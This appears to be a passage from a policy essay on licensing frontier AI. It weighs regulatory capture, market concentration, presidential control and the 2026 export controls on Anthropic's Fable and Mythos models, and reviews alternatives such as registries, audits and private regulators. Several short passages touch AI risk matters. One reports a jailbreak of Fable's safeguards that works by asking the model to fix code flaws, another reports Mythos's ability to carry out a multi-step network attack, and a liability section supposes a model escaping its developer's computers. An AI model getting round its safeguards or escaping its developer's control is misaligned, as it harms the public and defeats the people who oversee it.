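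The most recent evidence also points to weak rules as the bigger danger. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances of what they call mechanisms of capture. The most common arguments for the industry's position were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. Companies use these arguments against regulation, including licensing. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs, and news stories can only reveal influence that journalists have noticed.

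### When there are only a few developers

Kapoor and Narayanan think a market with few developers is dangerous in itself. They point out that thousands of applications already depended on one model, GPT-3.5, in 2023, so attackers could use a single flaw in it against all of them. They also worry about employers who screen job applicants with the same model. If ten employers use one program that wrongly rejects 20 percent of good applicants, all ten will reject the same people, whereas ten independent programs would almost never all reject the same good applicant. Finally, a few companies would decide what chatbots can talk about and might influence the opinions of very many users.

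Security can be an argument for or against relying on fewer models, because failures become rarer but larger. If 1,000 applications run on one model, and attackers have a 5 percent chance each year of finding a serious flaw in it, all 1,000 will be exposed together about once in 20 years, an average of 50 a year. If the applications are spread evenly over ten models, each with the same independent chance of a flaw, the average is still 50. But attackers will find at least one flaw in about 40 percent of years, usually exposing only 100 applications.

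Having more developers protects against a failure that hits everyone at once, but not against a criminal who can choose which model to misuse. If each of ten models has a 5 percent chance of weak safeguards, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them has weak safeguards. Someone who mainly fears biological weapons might therefore prefer a few closely watched developers, while someone who mainly fears a breakdown of the systems that hospitals and banks rely on might prefer many. Both the protection and the added risk of misuse shrink if the developers use similar methods and make the same mistakes.

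Jeremy Howard is more concerned about power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a direct reply to the Anderljung paper, he argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, just as nobody can make a computer that is impossible to misuse. He expects a regulator that insists on safety to push developers to keep the full model to themselves and sell the public a restricted service. People inside the company can then retrain the full model, study how it works and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead over everyone else will grow.

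Howard argues that a license would add to this by making newcomers ask permission to catch up. The board that granted permission could become "the most powerful group in the world," and people who wanted power would try to join it, get jobs at the licensed companies, or steal their models. If AI progress stalls, he considers the license merely unnecessary. His objection is strongest if AI becomes immensely powerful, the future that supporters of licensing worry about most, because the license would then put that power in very few hands.

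Howard's alternative has the same weakness. He wants broad access to powerful models, including open-source ones, because most people would use them to create and protect. That works if defenders can keep up with attackers, but broad access makes things worse if one attacker with a new pathogen can do more damage than thousands of defenders can prevent. Howard also says that developing a model cannot cause harm because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Developers now use their models internally well before release, so the distinction between development and use protects the public less than it seemed to in 2023.

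It is also unclear how much of the concentration a license would cause. There was still no licensing statute three years after Howard's essay, when Konwinski (2026) warned in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a handful of private companies were coming to decide who could work at the frontier. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and instead of "openness at all costs" he wants a shared research program with enough resources to compete. Such a program could coexist with licensing if the agency treated its application fairly.

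Anderljung and colleagues had conceded that a license could centralize power. They proposed that governments also be able to stop companies from abusing a dominant position, and that governments support wide access to AI systems with low risks and large benefits. These measures would do more to help customers than to answer Howard's objection, because people outside the licensed companies would still have no access to the most powerful models.

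### Can a license be unenforceable and still reduce competition?

Kapoor and Narayanan claim that governments could not enforce a license and that it would leave only a few companies able to build the best models. Some readers have objected that these claims are hard to reconcile, because a license that developers can ignore shouldn't reduce their number by much.

A licensing law could reduce competition and still fail to keep a model from the most worrying developers, if it stops honest developers and misses the others. Suppose 20 organizations could build a certain model. Four established companies get licenses, ten law-abiding newcomers decide that applying is too expensive, and six organizations ignore the law. Customers can now choose among four lawful suppliers instead of 14. Yet ten organizations still have the model, including the six that the government had most reason to worry about.

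For licensing to deter honest companies while others evade it, a license has to be expensive enough to matter and training has to be cheap enough to hide. Neither is true of the largest training runs today, but both would be true of a model that cost $1 million to train. The claims that licensing burdens honest companies and that others can evade it therefore both become more convincing as training gets cheaper, provided that the government lowers its threshold to cover cheaper models. If the threshold stays high, those models don't need a license, so licensing doesn't burden their developers.

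The effect on competition also depends on whether businesses can legally use unlicensed models. If an American startup can build a product on a free Chinese model, unlicensed developers still compete with licensed ones, which keeps prices down. A ban on such use would formally extend the licensing rules to more models, though criminals would ignore it. It would also do more damage to competition, because law-abiding customers such as hospitals and banks could use only licensed models.

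### Protecting the agency, and its alternatives

Anderljung and colleagues list several protections against capture. Regulators would involve many different interest groups when writing rules, rely on independent experts and reassess the rules regularly. Officials would rotate between roles and have to wait out a "cooling off" period before working for a company they had regulated.

Some of these safeguards would be difficult for an agency that already struggles to hire. Experts who accept a government salary partly because it may lead to a better-paid job would be less likely to join if they had to wait two years to take that job. The agency could pay them during the waiting period, and the expense would be small compared with the harm from a bad decision about a frontier model. Rotation would also lose expertise, because an examiner who has spent a year on Larch's models knows where to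 look for problems and a replacement doesn't.

Independent experts may also be hard to find. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that in a group of people at an AI ethics conference who were very critical of corporate influence, a large share had at some point been affiliated with DeepMind. University researchers often need a company's computers to study large models, and public money for computing would reduce that dependence. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government. They also suggest public advocates to speak for people without lobbyists. Most of their interviewees doubted that making companies disclose their lobbying would be enough.

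The subsidies that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for smaller developers would lower the cost of entry but do little about capture. A $4 million grant would reduce the cost of the newcomer's application from $5 million to $1 million, or 1 percent of a $100 million training run. It would not shorten the three-month wait, which cost nine times as much as the application in the earlier example. The agency could shorten the wait for newcomers by reviewing a company's first application before an established developer's fifth. It could also publish its reasons for each decision, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details, so that outsiders could compare how it treated newcomers and established developers.

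Industry can influence other forms of oversight in much the same way. Auditors want more work from the companies they examine and attend the same events as those companies' employees. Wei and colleagues recall that financial auditors came to share the industry's outlook before the 2008 crisis. Companies can usually afford to send more people than charities or universities can to the groups that write technical standards. Voluntary safety policies let companies write the first draft of what may later become law. Birhane and colleagues report that drafters working with industry weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI at each stage until protections for human rights became optional.

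*Both eyes open* argues that using several private regulators might make capture harder, because a company would have to influence all of them, but it does not model capture formally. But in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledge that private regulators selling their services to AI companies might help those companies cheat. The government would have to supervise the regulators, though watching five or ten of them might be easier than watching 1,000 companies.

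A company can gain more by influencing a licensing agency than by influencing an auditor. If it persuades an auditor to be lenient, it gets a better report, but its competitors can still sell their models. Those competitors would have to leave the market if the company persuaded a licensing agency to adopt a requirement that only it could meet. The agency therefore needs stronger protection than an auditor does against influence from both companies and elected officials.

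## Political control of the licensing decision

If a president could tell a licensing agency what to decide, a company that had quarreled with the White House might wait months for approval while a friendlier competitor got its license in a week. Congress has traditionally guarded against this by making some agencies independent of the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out the main way of making most regulators independent. The same month, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, though no law on licensing AI existed.

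### What makes an agency independent

Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, applies to release a model after its chief executive has publicly criticized the president, and the president tells the head of the agency to refuse. An official who can be fired for disobeying will find that order hard to resist, so Congress has given some officials fixed terms and protection from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Under the statute, the president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," which doesn't include disagreeing with the president about a case.

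Other protections can help even if the official is loyal to the president. If the agency has published its criteria, Larch can try to show that its model meets them. If the agency has to explain a refusal in writing, it needs a technical reason that other experts can check. And if Larch can appeal, a judge can ask whether the evidence supports that reason. Each protection is much weaker without the others. A judge can do little with a refusal without reasons, and a finding of "unacceptable risk" is hard to dispute if the agency hasn't published how much risk it accepts.

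They also have drawbacks. Criminals might learn from detailed reasons how to get around a model's safeguards, so the agency would have to keep some of the reasons secret. An appeal could outlast Larch's lead over its competitors, and winning it would then be worth little. Job security protects an official who has grown too close to the industry as well as one who resists the president.

The FDA, the model for many licensing proposals, is part of a cabinet department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the FDA could impose extra reviews on a drug for political reasons, and it expects an AI licensing agency to punish companies the government dislikes. It thinks retaliation is more likely with AI because people use models to produce speech.

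### What Congress can still promise

Soon after returning to office in 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who answers to the voters, so officials who use that power must answer to the president. The Court overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from removal.

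The justices ruled only on the FTC, but their reasoning would probably extend to an AI licensing commission. The majority stressed that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies in federal court. A licensing commission would have similar powers: writing criteria, deciding applications and taking violators to court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress likely can no longer protect members of commissions that wield executive power from removal without cause. A statute could still give AI commissioners seven-year terms, but the president could probably remove them at any time.

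The Court made an exception the same day for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, it held by five votes to four that the Federal Reserve belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power (DLA Piper, 2026). The majority also barred Congress from giving the Federal Reserve regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy" (Jones Day, 2026), so Congress could not use this exception by making it license AI models.

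Procedures are now the main protection Congress can offer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies carry out their work, so a statute could still require the agency to publish its criteria, give written reasons and allow appeals. The Senate could refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress could also require that a minimum number of commissioners be present for a decision, or that more than a simple majority approve it.

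Requiring votes from both parties to decide on a license would make it harder for a president to favor one company, but it could leave the country without a working regulator. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to grant or refuse a license. The president's allies could not decide anything alone, but the president could dismiss the two opponents and leave the commission unable to act. If the law required companies to wait for approval, this would block every new model, including those of friendly companies. If the law let companies go ahead after a deadline, all of them could release their models unexamined.

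The Court also left open whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, such as the people who would test Larch's model. If it can't, a statute could still require the agency to publish a summary of the testers' findings with each decision, so the public could see when a political appointee had overruled them.

A mistake in the design of a licensing law would be hard to correct. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced the power of these agencies, so Congress would need enough votes to override it. Legislators considering a licensing law should ask whether they would trust any future president with the power it creates.

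### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic already had bad relations with the government when it announced Mythos in April 2026. In February the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The dispute made it harder for outsiders to tell why the government later acted against Anthropic's models.

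Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. It gave access to selected private organizations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The attack would take people about 20 hours.

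By early May the administration was considering a system that would give it first access to such models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, talked of vetting new models "just like an FDA drug." The White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an executive order on May 21, but canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) relays reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become licensing and let China catch up.

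The canceled draft would have given the government a 90-day window before a model's release. The Brennan Center reports that Sacks dropped his opposition after the White House shortened the window to 30 days. That may have been a sensible compromise, since delays hurt developers. But an agency following ordinary rulemaking procedures would have had to publish the proposal, accept comments from anyone and explain the change.

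Trump signed the order on June 2. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the voluntary 30-day access period and leaves the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to be covered. The tests are classified, and developers can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get a model early. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

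The disclaimer in section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes and does not forbid officials to restrict a model under another law. Under section 5, departments keep their existing powers, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer therefore could not rely on section 3(c) to stop the government from holding back its model by other means, as the government did ten days later.

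### Two models off the market

By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its newest Mythos model with stronger safeguards, to the general public. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company by letter that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

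Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. The company believed that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do.

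Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Access returned on July 1, 19 days after the letter (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government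 on release protocols for current and future models. The last commitment most resembles a license because it gives officials a role in releases unrelated to the original complaint.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed the model to the government before launch, and on June 26 released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman said publicly that the government had requested the limited release and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release. The account does not mention any formal order against OpenAI.

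In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training. By December no statute appeared to have replaced the informal arrangement.

### Whether the president had the power

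In May, a month before the export controls, Ball and Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, asked whether any existing law would let the president compel companies to submit models for vetting. They looked at three statutes and quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject such a strained reading of either.

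The third, the Defense Production Act of 1950, was more promising because President Biden had used it in 2023 to require reports on AI testing. The act lets the president make companies give priority to defense contracts, and it lets the government encourage production of critical goods with loans and grants. It also lets the government gather information about industry, for example by inspecting a company's books. Ball and Frazier argue that this last power exists to find weak points in supply chains, and that forcing a company to hand over a model does not fit that purpose. They recommend a voluntary testing period instead.

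They did not consider export control law, which the Commerce Department used five weeks later. Commerce often uses private letters to require licenses for specific sales, such as a chip manufacturer's sales to a particular Chinese customer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), applying this power to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

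The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several other new features of the license requirement. Commerce had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce also treated online access to a model as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of online software. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence that Lutnick cited concerns particular countries, but the license requirement applied worldwide.

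An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. The government withdrew the controls on June 30, which may have reduced the chance of a clear ruling. Relying on the courts has a practical weakness, because a government can use a doubtful power for two or three weeks, get the commitments it wants, and stop before a judge decides.

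### Licensing without a licensing law

Analysts use "de facto licensing" to describe situations in which developers need official consent to release a model, although no statute requires it. Fable and Mythos fit this description between June 12 and June 30, because Anthropic needed an export license. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case, because OpenAI could legally have refused the request. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI also said it thought cooperation was the best way to get a wider release soon. A company might cooperate out of fear or because it wanted to help write the rules.

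When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball predicted that it would turn into compulsory licensing. His June essay in Hyperdimensional, *What Should Be Done*, describes licensing whose requirements nobody knows, including the government. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard, but they cleared both Fable and GPT-5.6 before finishing the August framework. Without a standard, companies could still get approval, but they could not tell what had earned it.

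Ball called the government's security concerns serious and said something had to be done about catastrophic risks, but he objected to the government's method. He also warned that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve only the companies on a government list, and that limiting access to a few companies would concentrate power among people who already have plenty.

Cato called the process, in which Anthropic had to negotiate privately, "somehow worse than a formal licensing process." It still considers FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" for AI, but says a formal regime would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasoning and hear appeals. It therefore asked Congress for a statute with clear criteria limited to significant risks, and with checks on the regulators. Ball compared the situation with cryptocurrency, where even committed libertarians in the industry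 came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement. He welcomed a bipartisan draft bill in Congress.

Neither Ball nor Cato had come to support licensing. They preferred a statute to unlimited government discretion, not to leaving companies alone, and the statute they wanted need not require a license. Their change of emphasis still gives them some common ground with supporters of licensing on published criteria and limits on officials. Anthropic, which would have to apply for any license, supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

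The Center for American Progress wants that power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but it worries that an unpublished process would be easy to abuse. For example, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election, and exclude the Democratic National Committee. Requiring partners to operate critical infrastructure and publishing a list of those that qualified would make such favoritism much harder to hide.

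Others thought the June order was a useful start. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that it laid the foundation for a mandatory regime, because testers can check objectively whether a model exploits a software flaw. It considers the voluntary framework inadequate because a reckless developer could ignore it. A shorter version from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026), whose director had proposed an FDA-style system, calls the order a sturdier foundation than Biden's. Both say the disclaimer rejects an FDA for AI. Just Security says the disclaimer was new in the final text, but Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same words from the leaked May draft.

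The hacking benchmark is a more limited basis than this suggests. As the tests of GPT-4 Turbo showed, a low score may only mean that the testers used the wrong software. More importantly, everyone already agreed that Mythos was very good at hacking. The dispute in June was about whether Fable's safeguards were strong enough, which a test of hacking ability could not settle. A mandatory regime would therefore also need a standard for safeguards. Anthropic says that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall could have stopped almost every release.

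The episode shows that the US government can get a frontier model withdrawn within hours, at least from a large American company that obeys the law. It also shows that people will suspect political motives when officials act in secret against a company they have been fighting, even if the danger is real. But the controls are weak evidence of how a good licensing statute would work, because they lacked most of the protections it would contain.

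A statute would not remove politics from the licensing decision either. The president would still nominate the head of the agency and, after *Slaughter*, could probably dismiss that person at will. Unless Congress also limited other powers, the Commerce Department could send an export control letter about a model that the licensing agency had already approved. This is a good reason to follow the Center for American Progress's recommendation that any new protections apply regardless of which law the government uses.

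### What a licensing law would have to contain

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a licensing law could survive in American courts, but that only Congress can create one. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court relied on in 2022 to strike down a climate rule, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Licensing an industry with more than $100 billion of private investment a year would surely count as a major question. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The paper is sympathetic to licensing, and Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

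Free speech is a harder problem. In the 1990s the US government required licenses to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because the rule stopped him from publishing his encryption program. In 1996 a district court agreed that the program was speech, but the case did not settle the question for other courts. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's parameters, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect it to protect what people write with a model's help.

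If courts treated releasing a model as speech, requiring a license would be a "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. Mark and Scher find that courts allow licensing of this kind if it has four safeguards. The table compares a possible AI law with the export controls of June 2026.

| Safeguard | What a licensing law could provide | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
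| Clear standards | Published tests and requirements for safeguards | Commerce published no standard |
| A prompt decision | A deadline, such as 30 days | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, with no public deadline |
| Review by a court | A fast appeal for the developer | A customer sued; the controls ended within weeks |
| A burden on the government to justify a refusal | Written reasons backed by evidence | Anthropic reported receiving only verbal evidence |

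The last safeguard conflicts with the idea of an FDA for AI, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. If the government had to justify each refusal, uncertainty would favor release. A law might combine the two by requiring Larch to submit the test results and the agency to explain, with evidence, why they were inadequate. The agency could do that more easily if Larch had skipped a test than if the test was unreliable.

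These safeguards might be unnecessary if the law were "content-neutral", meaning that it did not single out particular topics or opinions. Such a law would only have to be substantially related to an important government interest. But testing whether Larch's model produces instructions for making a pathogen depends on the content of its output, so a court might demand a compelling interest and a restriction aimed narrowly at it. Mark and Scher think biological weapons could meet this standard. They cite a 2010 decision that let the government ban training for terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. They warn that some judges may find the risk of losing control over AI too speculative.

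Procedural requirements could also make the agency very slow. Before a major rule takes effect, the White House can review the draft for up to 90 days, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can review the final version for up to another 90 days. These steps can take as long as 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Approval to collect information from companies is a separate process, and the times Mark and Scher list for its steps add up to 268 days. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind the leading models at hacking, so a new testing rule could take effect after the ability it was meant to detect had become freely available.

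Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from the White House reviews and the comment period. This would save time, but they proposed it before *Slaughter*. Congress can no longer rely on job protection, so a public comment period is one of the few remaining obstacles to a president who wants to change the criteria to suit a particular company. Removing the White House reviews is easier to defend, since it would reduce the president's control as well as the delay. For urgent changes, Congress could let a new test take effect immediately and require the agency to take comments afterward and respond to them.

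A license would also give its holder rights. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. Mark and Scher infer that the government might owe an AI developer notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker before revoking its license. The procedure required would depend on what the developer stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and how much the extra procedure would burden the government. They suggest licenses that expire unless renewed, so that a developer cannot claim a right to keep one forever. *Certified Safe* favors certificates without regular renewal, which would mean less paperwork but give the developer a stronger claim if the agency later tried to withdraw its certificate.

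The agency would also have to treat similar companies alike. In 2000, the Supreme Court let a homeowner's claim of unequal treatment go ahead against an Illinois village that had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, though it asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. Mark and Scher think AI companies would rarely win such cases, because the agency would only need a rational basis for the difference. They still advise the agency to document its evidence whenever it treats one developer more harshly.

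Courts have allowed the government to act first in an emergency and hold the hearing later, as when officials seize diseased food. A licensing law could likewise let the agency suspend an AI model immediately but require a hearing within, say, ten days. Under such a law, Lutnick could still have suspended Fable on a Friday evening, but the government would have had to defend its evidence before the end of June.

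## What critics would put in place of a license

Most critics of licensing still want the government to know what AI companies are doing, and many want outsiders to check the companies' work. They object mainly to an agency that can refuse permission, so their alternatives have to influence careless developers in some other way.

Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, hears that a competitor will launch a new model next week. To launch first, Larch schedules its own new model for Monday and skips most of the tests for whether the model can help people make biological weapons. A competent licensing agency would notice the missing tests and refuse the application. Most of the substitutes would allow the release, though some would penalize Larch for it.

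### A national registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 give the government a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would not hand over the models themselves.

Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. A bank that wanted to use Larch's model could ask for proof of registration, so the government would not have to find every violation by itself. Hadfield and her co-authors also expected the registry to expose suspicious developers, because registering is little burden for an honest company and one that avoids it deserves a closer look.

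*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-authored, works out the details of a registry. Developers would register a model before deployment and review the entry twice a year. Businesses that used unregistered models would face fines, and developers could lose a percentage of their annual turnover. The registry would set no safety standards, and developers would mostly submit information they already have.

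Larch could therefore register on Friday, truthfully list the few tests it had run, and release the model on Monday. An official alarmed by the entry could not stop the release. If Larch falsely claimed to have run the missing tests, the government could remove the model from the registry, and customers would have to stop using it. The government could not remove the model just for being dangerous.

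Hadfield and colleagues would also penalize "inadequate" disclosures. If that word meant an official could reject Larch's entry for listing too few tests, Larch would have to run more and wait for approval, which would make the registry a license. McKernon and colleagues guard against this by ruling out mandatory standards, but the 2023 proposal describes registration as a foundation for licensing if the public later wants it.

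Even a simple registry needs enforcement. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials, whose sponsors must report their results to a federal database. Sponsors had broken the reporting rules in almost 55 percent of the trials sampled. They risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone. But there is evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. A few frontier developers would be easier to pursue than thousands of trial sponsors, if the government were willing.

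### Incident reports and supervised audits

Guha and colleagues would start with incident reporting, which the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration already use. Reports could cover harm, such as a wrong diagnosis by a medical AI system, and dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone, such as designing a pathogen. The agency that collected the reports would pass them to the responsible regulator, or find that none was responsible. A registry would help the agency tell whether two reports concerned the same model and which other models might have the same fault.

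This would take few staff and could reveal problems that no tester had thought of. But the reports about Larch's model would only start after Monday, so they would be most useful for faults that cause many small accidents before a large one. If the model can help make a weapon, the first user to discover this might want to build one and have no intention of reporting it. The agency would need a separate legal power to make Larch withdraw the model.

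An audit could find missing tests before a model is released. Guha and colleagues want independent auditors, supervised by a government body, to verify what AI companies say about their models. Their example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accounting firms that audit American public companies. To keep auditors independent, the law could require that they be paid from a common fund and restrict the other services they sell to the companies they audit. In their policy brief, Guha and colleagues warn that without such rules, auditors who work as "hired guns" under flexible standards may approve almost anything.

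Suppose an auditor reports that Larch skipped the tests. Larch's directors might postpone the release to avoid embarrassment, or a customer might cancel a contract. But if the law requires only an audit, Larch has complied and can still release the model. Guha and colleagues point out that mandatory government review of audits before deployment "can function as a licensing regime." Under such a review, Larch would again have to wait for an official's decision, although the auditor would have done most of the agency's work.

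### A few weeks' warning

Ball and Frazier suggested a voluntary arrangement in May 2026, when the White House was considering a review of new models. Developers would give CAISI, the government's testing center, any model with important new abilities two or three weeks before its general release. If CAISI found that the model threatened computer networks, it would immediately tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect them. CISA could then use an existing emergency fund to help local governments, companies and others find and repair weaknesses.

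The purpose is to give defenders a head start. CAISI would not have to decide whether a model was safe enough to sell, which is the hardest problem in licensing, and Congress would not have to pass a new law. But the director of CISA could use the emergency powers only if a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently." Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a powerful hacking model would probably count as significant. It is less clear that a general danger of attacks would count as a specific incident.

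Larch could refuse to take part, or take part and ignore the results. Ball and Frazier rely on its fear of bad publicity to prevent this. If a developer released a strong hacking model just before an election, for example, losing candidates might blame the model for their defeat. The risk of such blame would influence a well-known company more than an obscure one, and might not influence a company in a hurry, which may be betting that nothing will go wrong. Two or three weeks is also a short time to repair thousands of local government networks, and CISA's fund would do nothing about biological weapons.

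Whether a test period is really voluntary depends on what else the government can do to a company that declines. A developer that remembered the export controls on Anthropic's models might treat the next request for early access as an order.

### Private regulators for hire

*Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield and Clark, begins by arguing that legislatures and agencies can't turn broad goals for AI into technical requirements fast enough. It adds that when they leave the job to industry standards bodies, unelected engineers end up making choices about fairness and acceptable risk.

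Hadfield and Clark would have the government choose the goals and let private regulators compete to find ways to achieve them. Every company in the regulated field would have to hire a government-licensed regulator. The regulator could write rules, monitor the company, impose requirements and collect fines. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protected the public, because a regulator that failed to meet the government's goals could lose its license.

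In one of their examples, which fits Larch's case, the government announces a date by which all frontier developers must have a contract with a licensed testing company. To get a license, a testing company must convince a group of experts that its methods give "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain biological agents. The requirement starts as a general principle, and the experts make it more specific as they learn which methods work.

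Larch's regulator could fine it for skipping the tests, or require it to complete them before any release. The second option would make Larch get permission, as a license would, but from a company it had chosen and could replace. That choice protects Larch against a slow or unreasonable regulator, but it also lets Larch look for a lenient one, so the government has to notice when a regulator is too lenient.

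The government can judge private regulators by their results much more easily for common accidents than for rare catastrophes. It could compare private regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. But suppose five private regulators oversee frontier AI developers, and three years pass without anyone using AI to make a biological weapon. All five have a perfect record, including one that hardly tests anything. To tell them apart, the government would have to examine their methods, which takes much of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply.

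Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need technical experts, though perhaps fewer. They also say that competition among private regulators might fail if a field has only two or three companies to regulate, and frontier AI does not have many more. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings about weak supervision. McKernon and colleagues cite problems with credit ratings and Boeing's certification to argue that the government should run the model registry itself and build its own expertise. The two proposals, both co-written by Hadfield, could work well together if the registry came first, because its staff would learn enough to supervise private regulators later.

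### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball's 2025 plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let AI companies choose whether to join a private standards body. A government commission would license several of these bodies, and each would publish safety and security standards and audit its member companies about once a year. In return, a certified company would be immune from lawsuits by people harmed when a customer misuses its model.

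*Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out limits to this protection. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if a model escaped from the developer's own computers and did damage. The private body could withdraw protection from a company that broke the standards. The government could also revoke the private body's license, which would end protection for every company that body had certified.

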